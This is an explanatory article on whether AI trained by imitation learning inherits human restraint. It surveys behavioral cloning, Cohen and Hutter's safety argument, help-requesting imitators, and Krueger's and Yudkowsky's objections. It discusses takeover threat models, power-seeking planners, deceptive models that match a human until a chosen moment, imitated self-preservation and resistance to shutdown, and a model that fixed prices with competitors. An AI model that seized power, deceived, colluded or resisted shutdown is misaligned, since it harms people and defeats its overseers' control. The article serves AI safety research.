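# Whether AI trained to imitate people also acquires their restraint

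## Behavioral cloning, side constraints and how language models are trained

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to copy recorded behavior, usually that of people. Engineers have trained self-driving cars and robot arms this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, get much of their ability from predicting text that people wrote. Most people usually show restraint. They pass up chances to profit, keep promises that no longer suit them, and rarely try to seize control of the firm they work for. They also plan, compete and sometimes cheat. Researchers disagree about how much of each kind of behavior an AI picks up by copying, and about whether the restraint lasts once developers train the system further or once it becomes more capable than the people it copied.

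In this literature, the demonstrator is the person or group whose behavior the AI copies, and the imitator is the AI. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both as policies, meaning rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. They write that when an imitator acts, we probably want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time.

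### Behavioral cloning

The simplest way to build an imitator is behavioral cloning. Developers collect pairs, each made of a context (what the person saw) and an action (what the person then did). For any context, the model puts out a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the model so that the action the person really took becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is an average over the N recorded pairs:

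loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(human action | context)

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the same objective under its usual name, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

Suppose ten recorded drivers approached the same amber light, and nine braked while one sped up. A model that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives braking 0.9, matching the drivers, has a loss of 0.325, the lowest possible on these data. A more careful model that gives braking 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.470, because it gives so little probability to speeding up, which one driver did. A model that always braked would have an infinite loss.

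So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the recorded frequencies, including those of bad conduct. The loss also has no term for results, so getting through the junction quickly or safely does not in itself lower it. Cloning therefore does not train the model to behave better than the drivers did, or directly train it to find cleverer ways of getting what they wanted.

### How small errors grow

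The training loss measures how well a clone imitates people in situations that people reached. When the clone acts on its own, its actions can lead it into situations that people rarely encountered. For example, a driving clone might steer slightly too close to the edge of the road. Human drivers seldom went there, so the data contain few examples of steering back, and the clone's next action is less reliable and may take it even closer to the edge. Engineers call this compounding error.

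Suppose a clone errs on one step in a thousand in familiar situations, and its task takes a hundred steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be 0.1. If the first error instead led the clone into unfamiliar situations where it got every later step wrong, the expected number would be about 5. In general, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an error rate of ε can lead to as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the maximum number of mistakes.

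In their remedy, DAgger, the clone acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the clone is trained again with those answers added to the data. This works, but it needs an expert on hand, which is often expensive or impossible.

The quadratic figure is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations an imitator needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that total payoffs stay within a fixed range and that some setting of the model reproduces the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the dependence on length returns when the second assumption fails. That assumption presumably fails for any network trained on the writing of millions of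 people, since no setting of its weights will match all of them perfectly.

When a clone drifts away from the situations in its training data, it also leaves behind the examples of good conduct. The data show people respecting limits they encountered, but show much less about what people would do in situations nobody has faced.

### Which training stages are imitation

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an openly released model that was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on roughly 100 billion more from a mixture weighted toward science and reasoning. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but has had no training as an assistant.

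Pre-training is behavioral cloning, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* states explicitly. The context is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the one given above. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training text, but they mostly demonstrated writing. A novelist can describe a fraud without committing one, and a base model trained on the novel learns to produce the description.

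Everything after this is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as the same next-word training continued on a smaller set of curated dialogues, in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. The loss is the same, so this is also imitation, but of a much more carefully selected demonstrator. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) see post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model learns to simulate in pre-training.

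In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces its own answers or actions, which are then scored. The score may come from a second model fitted to human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely, even if nobody demonstrated or intended it. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's action probabilities move away from those of an earlier version.

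Many developers also use preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. People contribute by judging the answers, not by providing examples to copy.

In practice, training can alternate between imitation and RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RL for reasoning famous. It began with fine-tuning on curated examples of long reasoning, followed by RL, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, and finally more RL. The second fine-tuning stage uses the cloning loss, but much of what the model copies was produced by a model already optimized for score. A training stage can therefore be called "imitation" even when the demonstrator is not human.

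### Side constraints and other reasons for holding back

The term "side constraint" comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy. A side constraint is a limit on which actions are allowed, and it holds even when breaking it would serve one's goals better. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can prevent a riot, and so save ten innocent people, by executing one innocent person. A sheriff whose goal is to minimize innocent deaths will carry out the execution, but one who treats "do not kill the innocent" as a side constraint will refuse, even though ten people will die.

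The sheriff refuses even though the rioters would violate the same right he is respecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, for Nozick, violating someone's right against being killed is not justified even when it would minimize violations of that right. He left a possible exception, in a footnote, for avoiding "catastrophic moral horror".

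An invented example shows how a side constraint differs from a penalty. A system ranks plans by profit, and an honest plan earns 60 while a plan that includes a lie earns 100. If the designer subtracts 50 points for lying, the honest plan wins, 60 to 50. But if the lying plan's profit rises to 200, it wins, 150 to 60. A side constraint would remove the lying plan before the ranking, however profitable it was. At ordinary stakes, both systems would choose the honest plan, so an observer could not tell them apart.

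Human restraint is much broader than this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. These are not quite side constraints in Nozick's sense, since Thorstad admits he may sometimes compromise his scruples, though he will not abandon them for a large gain. He adds that most people don't attempt world domination partly because they expect to fail and partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

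Four people might walk past a bank without robbing it, each for a different reason. One thinks robbery is wrong, another is afraid of prison, a third would rob it but doesn't know how to open the vault, and the fourth has enough money and would rather be gardening. The second might rob the bank if the cameras were off, the third if given the vault codes, and the fourth if money ran short. A log of who walked past would record all four identically, so an imitator that fits the log perfectly could have learned any of these reasons, or none of them. Written text contains more information than such a log because people write about their reasons as well as their actions, though what they write about them isn't always true.

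### Why power helps with most goals

The worry that AI systems will seek power (resources, influence, freedom from correction) rests on the idea that power is useful whatever one wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Gaining options without losing any can improve the best available result and can never make it worse. Suppose an agent must choose between a room that offers only outcome A and a room that offers a choice of A or B. If agents' goals are equally likely to favor either outcome, half of them prefer B and take the second room. The other half are indifferent between the rooms, so if they toss a coin, half of them take the second room too. An agent whose goals we don't know therefore has a three-quarters chance of choosing the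 room with more options. Survival also preserves options, since a destroyed agent has no choices left, and the same is more loosely true of money, energy and computing power.

Tarsney limits the argument's scope because most real choices open some options and close others, and then neither choice counts as giving the agent more power unless we know its goals. He expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad objects to a different step. He argues that the usefulness of power to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so at the price of catastrophic harm to everyone else, because agents usually care about several things at once. The dispute over imitation is about whether a trained imitator has anything that plays the role of those other concerns.

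### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer has the complete logs of 1,000 human buyers, including their emails to suppliers, the quotes they received and the orders they placed. Occasionally a buyer could get a better price by misleading a supplier, for example by inventing a lower quote from a rival. In those situations, 20 of the buyers (2%) mislead the supplier and the other 980 don't. The firm trains a language model to imitate the buyers from these logs, then gives it a budget and an email account.

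At the start of a negotiation in which a bluff would help the buyer, nothing in the email thread shows what sort of buyer is writing, so the clone with the lowest loss bluffs 2% of the time, or about 200 times in 10,000 such negotiations. Once the clone has bluffed, the thread contains a false quote, and its errors can compound because every thread like that in the logs came from one of the 20 dishonest buyers. The clone's best prediction of the next message is now what a dishonest buyer would write, and the chance that it lies again is well above 2%.

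The logs also record a lot of competent, legitimate scheming. Buyers kept a second supplier interested so that the first could not take advantage of them, bought ahead of shortages, and talked their managers into larger budgets. The emails of the 980 who did not mislead anyone mostly look alike, though their reasons differed. Some thought it was wrong, some were afraid of losing their jobs, some never thought of it, and others were content with a decent price and wanted to go home.

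The firm then decides that the agent pays too much, and trains it further with RL, scoring it only on price. Which of these had the model already copied from the buyers: their refusal to lie, their fear of getting caught, their willingness to settle, their planning? Which of them remain after the further training?

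## The view that imitating humans produces restrained AI

One answer to the purchasing-agent question is that the model copied people's restraint along with everything else, which is reassuring about the worst outcomes. People sometimes lie to suppliers, but nobody has taken over the world, so a machine that does what people do presumably won't either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for getting AI systems to do what their users intend, grants that an agent that imitates well-behaved humans closely enough should behave well itself. It also predicts that other methods will outperform imitation in the long run, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates.

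Michael Cohen proposed a more ambitious use of imitation in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. He imagined putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and files, recording what they typed, and training a model to type the same things. The group could be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. The imitators would run much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them, so Cohen wondered whether they could police the world well enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments, he wrote that imitation ought to produce a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" planner, because people plan that way.

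### The argument from indistinguishability

The fullest statement of the view comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which appeared in *AI Magazine* that November. Their core argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone else defenseless.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
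3. So an AI that gained total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. A sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
5. So it will probably not cause human extinction in this way.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Better training brings an imitator closer to human behavior, which has not included taking over the world, whereas it brings an RL agent closer to the highest possible score, whatever behavior that takes. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts that an imitator will cause a catastrophe bears the burden of proof and must carefully support every step of the argument. They then rebut six such arguments, including David Krueger's suggestion that optimal planning is simpler to learn than human planning, and several in which a goal-seeking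 subroutine inside the network takes control of its output.

The argument doesn't depend on why people hold back. Of the four people who walked past the bank, the one who was afraid and the one who couldn't open the vault support the argument as well as the one with a conscience, as long as an AI that imitates them also walks past.

The conclusion concerns only extinction, so it doesn't show that an imitator is honest or harmless. A clone of the 1,000 buyers that bluffs in 2% of negotiations is an excellent imitation, and a clone of con artists would cheat people about as often as con artists do. The argument also covers only pure imitation, not models that developers later train with RL. Cohen and Hutter think long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible, pose a serious extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.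 Developers of current AI agents use both imitation and RL, so at best the argument shows that the imitation part of the training doesn't pose this risk.

### An imitator that asks for help

Premise 4 is a prediction about future systems. In their earlier paper on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues tried to prove something like it for one design. Most earlier proofs assume that the learner practices in an environment that restarts, but theirs allows no restarts. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart the relationship after a bad email.

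Their imitator works as follows.

1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every action after every possible history, and each has a starting weight. The list can be infinite. It could contain every computer program that outputs such probabilities, with shorter programs getting more weight.
2. Whenever the real demonstrator acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
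3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top few. A model makes the cut if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
4. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it hands the decision to the demonstrator, whose choice then goes back into step 2.

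Suppose a bluff would help in a negotiation, and the imitator has kept three models of the human buyer. The models assign probabilities of 0%, 2% and 5% to a bluff, and 100%, 98% and 95% to an honest reply. The minimums are 0% for bluffing and 95% for honesty, so the imitator replies honestly 95% of the time and asks a human buyer the other 5%. If the human bluffs, the weight of the model that gave bluffing a 0% chance falls to zero. The next time it faces the same situation, the imitator bluffs 2% of the time, replies honestly 95% of the time and asks 3% of the time.

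Disagreement between the models produces requests, and the answers reduce the disagreement, which is why requests become rare. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of available actions and w is the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator. An infinite sum like this is finite only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the imitator queries less and less often, though it may never stop.

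The safety result comes from using the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives an action. If the true model is among those kept, this probability can't be higher than the true one, so the imitator never picks an action on its own initiative more often than the demonstrator would. Including the actions that the demonstrator picks when asked, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. These factors multiply from step to step, so rare requests help keep the whole course of events close to what the demonstrator would have produced. The probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% if α is a thousandth of w.

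Now take some bad event that could happen within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The chance that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model stays among those kept, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This bound shrinks toward zero as p does. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the imitator won't either, unless the true model has dropped out.

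Cohen and colleagues tested the design in a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients quit if the recommendations stop resembling what they want. The imitator began with 531,441 possible models of the employee and ran for 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it deferred to the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a restaurant in three-eighths of the steps, or roughly 12,300 times per run, so the employee made about 4% of the restaurant decisions.

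The formula's guarantee is far weaker than the simulation's result. With the travel agency's settings and equal starting weights for all the models, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound then falls below 100%, and so rules anything out, only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. In practice, the demonstrator would never cause such events. Cohen suspected that much tighter bounds were possible, and asked for help finding them when he announced the result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

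### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The proof holds only if the imitator's list of models includes the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They hope that a close enough approximation would do, but have not proved it. The designers also have to set α well below w, which requires estimating the true model's starting weight, and the paper offers no general guidance on how to do that.

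The last two results also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A supplier who haggles harder after learning that the buyer is a machine would break this assumption.

The imitator may also have to make too many requests. In the comments on the 2021 post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a bad case with N models, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. If the models disagree at every decision, the imitator has to ask every time. The number of requests then grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a model as complicated as a human being. Cohen called the case "pretty preposterous". He argued that most wrong models of a person make bad predictions almost at once, so each early answer eliminates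 a large share of them, and the number of requests in that phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

Christiano accepted that this would hold for a while, but he was worried about the models left at the end, which match the demonstrator perfectly until some well-chosen moment. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a variant of the algorithm for which the number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the total starting weight of such models to the weight of the true one. Christiano and Cohen did not settle how large this ratio is. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected it to be manageable, because a deceptive model has to compute both what the human would do and when to depart from it, which should make it more complicated than the true one.

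Even if the number of requests were small, nobody knows how to run the algorithm at scale. It has to track the weights of a vast list of models, which is impossible if the list contains every program. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the calculation possible in principle, but still far from practical. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a later paper that uses the same imitator to restrain RL agents, calls a tractable approximation an open question and says that no state-of-the-art language model works this way. Evan Hubinger raised a related problem in the 2021 discussion. Ordinary training searches for a single network that fits the data, so there are no rival networks whose disagreement could trigger a request for help. Hubinger thought that most of the danger lay in such differences between real training and the Bayesian ideal.

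Later work avoids Bayesian methods. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor, and that tries to maximize its chance of never causing a catastrophe. They assume that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is probably safe in this one too. They show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks only rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, the agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also pursue a reward.

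In all of these results, the safety comes largely from the imitator asking for help in unfamiliar situations. A language model trained by ordinary behavioral cloning has no such step and samples a token even when it is unsure. So the theorem shows that a restrained imitator is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence about the imitators that companies have built.

### Ability or will

In April 2024 Vasco Grilo shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called Matthew disputed the first premise. He pointed out that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to. The record therefore contains no data on what people would do if they could, and he could easily imagine some of them subjugating everyone else. Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would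 make them powerful enough to be dangerous.

Grilo replied that most people don't want power that leads to total control. A random person who received $10 million would probably put it in index funds and enjoy life rather than take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an AI that imitated them well would avoid gaining it suddenly. And people often want power because they want praise, which nobody could give them if humanity were extinct.

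Matthew accepted that extra wealth matters less and less to people, and that a good imitator would share this attitude and so avoid very large risks. He rejected most of the rest of the argument. In his view, people gain power slowly because they can't gain it fast. He also expected that at least 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and keep it.

Matthew's first premise seems to be right about what people have done, and an imitator in situations that people have faced will probably do the same. But an imitator is supposed to do what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. If it has a workable plan for taking over, and the demonstrator would have used such a plan, a faithful imitator uses it. Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on human inability at one point, when they argue that an imitator continuing a story about a superintelligence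 would not take over the real world because human authors don't know how to write a plan that works.

The second premise holds up better, because people's reluctance to let everyone die doesn't come from a lack of opportunity. The argument therefore gives some reason to think imitators wouldn't cause extinction, but little reason to think they wouldn't impose a tyranny. Even if very few people would seize power, a large group of imitators could include one that would. If one person in a hundred would do so given a safe chance, and a developer ran 1,000 imitators that each behaved like a different person, the chance that at least one would be willing is over 99.99%. Grilo answered worries of this kind by arguing that the other imitators would hold it back, since no single one is likely to become vastly more powerful than the rest overnight.

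Relying on weakness also conflicts with supporters' plans for imitation. Cohen's 2019 plan required imitators that could police the world. Cole Wyeth, who defends the approach in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, hopes to speed up a faithful simulation of a human until it amounts to a superhuman safety researcher. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the same advantages as a danger. An imitator learns from the writing of vast numbers of people, so it can plan with more knowledge than any one person has, and it can use fast search, write its own tools and copy itself. An imitator strong enough for Cohen's or Wyeth's purposes may well have options that its demonstrators never had.

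### When exact imitation is impossible

Christiano had raised a different objection in *Against mimicry*, an essay that Cohen answered in the comments on his 2019 post. Christiano saw the appeal of a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do", because it rules out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way. But he worried that real machines can't match human performance exactly in any rich domain, and so have to fall short somehow.

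His example is a robot learning to stack blocks by imitating a human, who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot then imitates the human best by knocking the blocks over every time, even though its designers want it to stack them slowly and successfully. Slow stacking never matches what the human does, while knocking the blocks over matches it 5% of the time. Knocking them over also gives a lower cloning loss.

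The harder it is for an AI to reproduce people's restrained behavior, the more its imitation will shift toward the other things people do. Suppose a purchasing agent is trained to imitate the human buyers in a company's logs. The honest buyers get discounts by phoning an old contact, which the agent can't do, while the dishonest 2% invent a rival quote by email, which it can. If the agent has no other way to behave as the buyers did, bluffing every time is the closest it can come to matching the whole group.

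Cohen replied that the blocks example describes an imitator with too little data or a bad method of prediction, and that a good approximation of ideal prediction would learn to do everything a human does that it is capable of learning. He said that wishing the robot would just stack the blocks amounts to wishing for safe AI in general, and that if someone finds a safe method that is better than imitation, people should use it. His reply works better for text than for robots, because a language model can produce any sentence a person can type and falls short only in predicting which sentence comes next. Those predictions are still imperfect, and Christiano's point was that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates behavior it can't match exactly.

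*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures the squared distance between the texts a model writes and the texts people write, with zero meaning identical. If the best available setting of a network has a squared distance of 0.0001, next-token prediction on texts of 1,000 tokens can choose a setting with a squared distance on the order of 0.1, even with unlimited data. The data contain enough information to do much better, but the known method for extracting it takes too much computation to be practical. In the worst case, the squared distance grows with the length of the text under any training objective that simply adds up a loss for each token.

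Such distances don't distinguish clumsy errors from ruthless ones. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen argued that moderate errors about human values would be tolerable, because an imitator would have to be badly wrong about people to care nothing for human life. Cohen expected one that was only slightly wrong to still pursue its goals lazily and with common sense, as people do. This is plausible if mistakes are about equally likely in every direction, but much less reassuring if imitators tend to learn people's planning before their laziness.

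## The view that imitating capable humans copies their planning and power-seeking

Other researchers expect imitation to copy people's planning more reliably than the laziness Cohen was counting on. Skilled people get results by planning ahead, so a machine that does what they do has to plan ahead too, but it may not pick up the habits that make people stop early.

Some of an imitator's ambition would be copied from humans. A good clone of the buyers in the purchasing example will scheme for lower prices and larger budgets, as they did. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on human text plausibly leads models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that human-like drives combined with superhuman abilities could be dangerous. Michael Cohen co-wrote the paper, and its claim is compatible with the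 argument he made with Hutter, since an AI could resist shutdown without killing everyone. A language model running a simulated business has also fixed prices with its competitors, but its developers had trained it with RL as well as imitation, so the case is weak evidence about imitation alone.

A more troubling possibility is an imitator with more ambition than anyone it copied.

### Copying experts takes some planning

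An imitator of a chess player could be a table listing every position the player has faced and the move they chose. The table would be little use in a new game, because most positions after the opening would not be in it. A program that works out moves by looking ahead, even crudely, can predict moves in positions it has never encountered. Training on enough games should therefore favor programs that reproduce some of the player's reasoning.

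Maia is a family of neural networks that predict the moves of human chess players at a given level without looking ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that each successive Maia model, trained on stronger players than the last, improved by much less than the players did. In Go, programs that purely imitated top experts and masters had reached only a middling expert level.

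Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added the missing calculation. His system takes the 16 moves that the newest Maia model rates most likely, has the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each one by searching ahead, and adjusts Maia's probabilities to fit the moves people played. On fast games by people rated above 3000 on the website Lichess, it predicted the move 66.1% of the time, against 60.1% for Maia alone. Carlson also trained versions with and without Stockfish's evaluations on the same data, and the evaluations accounted for the improvement in predicting players rated above 2800. They helped most where Maia's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it.

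The improvement in the loss grew with skill, from 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 to 21.9% for those above 3000. It was under 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but most of their positions lacked Stockfish evaluations, so that figure doesn't show how much calculation weaker players do. A different system, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), offers a better test across all levels. Adding search raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

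An imitator of the very best players benefits from planning but may not need much. Even for players rated above 3000, the move the human played was among Maia's 16 suggestions 99.7% of the time. Carlson cites older psychological research in which chess masters calculated little more than weaker players and differed mainly in which moves they noticed. Matilda also draws on an engine that plays far better than any human, but its training pushes its predictions toward the moves humans chose. An imitator can therefore contain a powerful planner without behaving superhumanly, at least in situations like those in its training data.

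Language models do some planning too. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave openly released Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and of these models only the one with 14 billion parameters was consistently right. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the coming word, and switching them off made the correct "an" less likely.

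The planning was short-range. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even the larger ones didn't build the line to lead up to it. These models are small by current standards, and the ability grew with size, so the result is a poor guide to what the largest models do internally. Models can also plan by writing out their reasoning, which this study did not set out to measure.

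### Krueger's argument about lost limits

Suppose, then, that a good imitator has to contain some version of human planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that the version it learns could be dangerous:

1. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained on human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which includes planning.
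2. The approximation will probably not be exact.
3. The imitator might therefore plan toward goals nobody intended, and such a planner would be likely to seek things that help with most goals, such as resources and survival.

His example was a person who looks only a limited distance ahead, or whose satisfaction has an upper limit. The AI might learn the person's way of planning without that limit.

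For example, a buyer might be able to pay $10 million for exclusive rights to a scarce component, which would bring in $1 million a year indefinitely. A buyer who looks five years ahead counts $5 million in benefits and declines. A planner with no time limit accepts, and would accept even at $1 billion, because the income eventually exceeds any price. But if every deal in the company's logs pays off within a year, the two planners make the same choices on all of them. A model can also miss a ceiling on how much a buyer values savings. If a buyer doesn't care about savings beyond $1 million, and no recorded deal saved that much, a model without the ceiling fits the records equally well.

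The argument applies to anything whose decisions look like long-term planning, so an AI that imitated a whole company could lose the company's limits too. Krueger also listed objections, including that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and that developers could choose models that are unable to learn planning. He wrote that he was very unsure how much the problem mattered.

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that training will recover a person's real goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a reward function R, which encodes what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer records the resulting behavior, p(R), but for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behavior. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or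 may hate tea and reliably choose what they hate.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove the problem. If a set of wants R and a way of acting on them p together fit the behavior, so does the pair (−p, −R), which reverses both and takes a program of almost the same length to describe. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, and argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex.

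This is a serious obstacle for a system that works out what people want and then pursues it with a better planner. It matters less for a pure imitator. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and an imitator with that knowledge could copy the person perfectly without working out what they want. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the records cover only some situations, because two pairs of planner and goals that both fit the records can predict different behavior elsewhere.

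### Is optimal planning simpler than human planning?

In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader defended imitation with an early version of the argument from indistinguishability. Krueger replied that he didn't expect developers working to a deadline to achieve indistinguishable imitation. He worried that a learner biased toward simplicity would acquire something like a planning process rather than something like a lookup table.

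Cohen and Hutter develop this into their Simplicity of Optimality Argument. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so the simplest description of some human actions may be that they achieve X optimally. An imitator that learns this description would do whatever is optimal in similar situations, and the optimal way to guarantee almost any goal may be to take control of humanity and devote all available resources to that goal.

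Simplicity is usually measured by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the behavior. A program for optimal planning can be short because it only has to try every plan, predict the results, and pick the best, whereas a program for a particular person has to include their habits, fatigue, scruples and systematic errors. The preference for simplicity also has empirical support, since *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports that a real base model was slow to rule out simple behaviors.

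But a short program may be impossible to run. No network can try every plan, so a realistic alternative to the human model would be an approximate planner whose own shortcuts also take bits to describe. Nobody knows how much of the simplicity advantage would remain.

Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that a predictor has to account for all of its data. Most human actions are plainly not optimal, so the model needs a description of human planning anyway. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and optimal planning in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". Reusing the description of human planning takes very little extra information, while switching to optimal planning in special cases requires extra bits to specify when. The optimal planner would avoid this problem only if a developer assembled a dataset in which every action was optimal, and people can't generally recognize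 such actions.

Critics of this view deny that human effort ever looks like unlimited optimization. Some people spend hours on the wording of a paper, and engineers work for years to make smaller chips, but nobody has first taken over the world to make sure that the paper or the chip would turn out well. They think the argument is plausible only because "competence" means ordinary good work when it describes the training data and unlimited optimization when it describes what the imitator will do.

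One possible objection is that the two explanations are nearly identical as programs, perhaps differing only in a time limit, so training could easily produce the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced learner will probably make a small change if it improves the fit. This is convincing when adding the time limit improves the fit. But in the case of the scarce component, every recorded deal paid off within a year, so adding the limit would not improve the fit, and nothing in training would lead the learner to add it.

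Cohen had made a similar case to Krueger in 2019. He argued that a Bayesian predictor would immediately discard any hypothesis in which the person being imitated was a world-conquering planner, because the person would not behave that way. Krueger called this a very good argument, but thought that neural networks might learn differently. A network might suddenly learn that people plan and only later learn how limited their planning is, so in the meantime it would plan without those limits.

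That interval may do no harm if developers use only the finished model and training has corrected the planning by then. But developers stop training long before a model predicts everything well, so the correction could still be missing in situations the data rarely cover. Human limits on large and unusual projects would be among the last things such a network learned.

### A reasoner inside the imitator

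In a 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter cite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, argued that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must have the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Means-end reasoning is working backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. In Cohen and Hutter's expanded version of the argument, this inner reasoner then discovers that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends, and acts accordingly.

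*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human words expose only the surface of human thinking, so most of the process is missing from any dataset. Yudkowsky considers it hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on such words unless the system contains "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". Such a system, he argues, would no longer work as an imitation of human thought. It might reproduce our restraint only as an actor does, by working out what a restrained person would do next.

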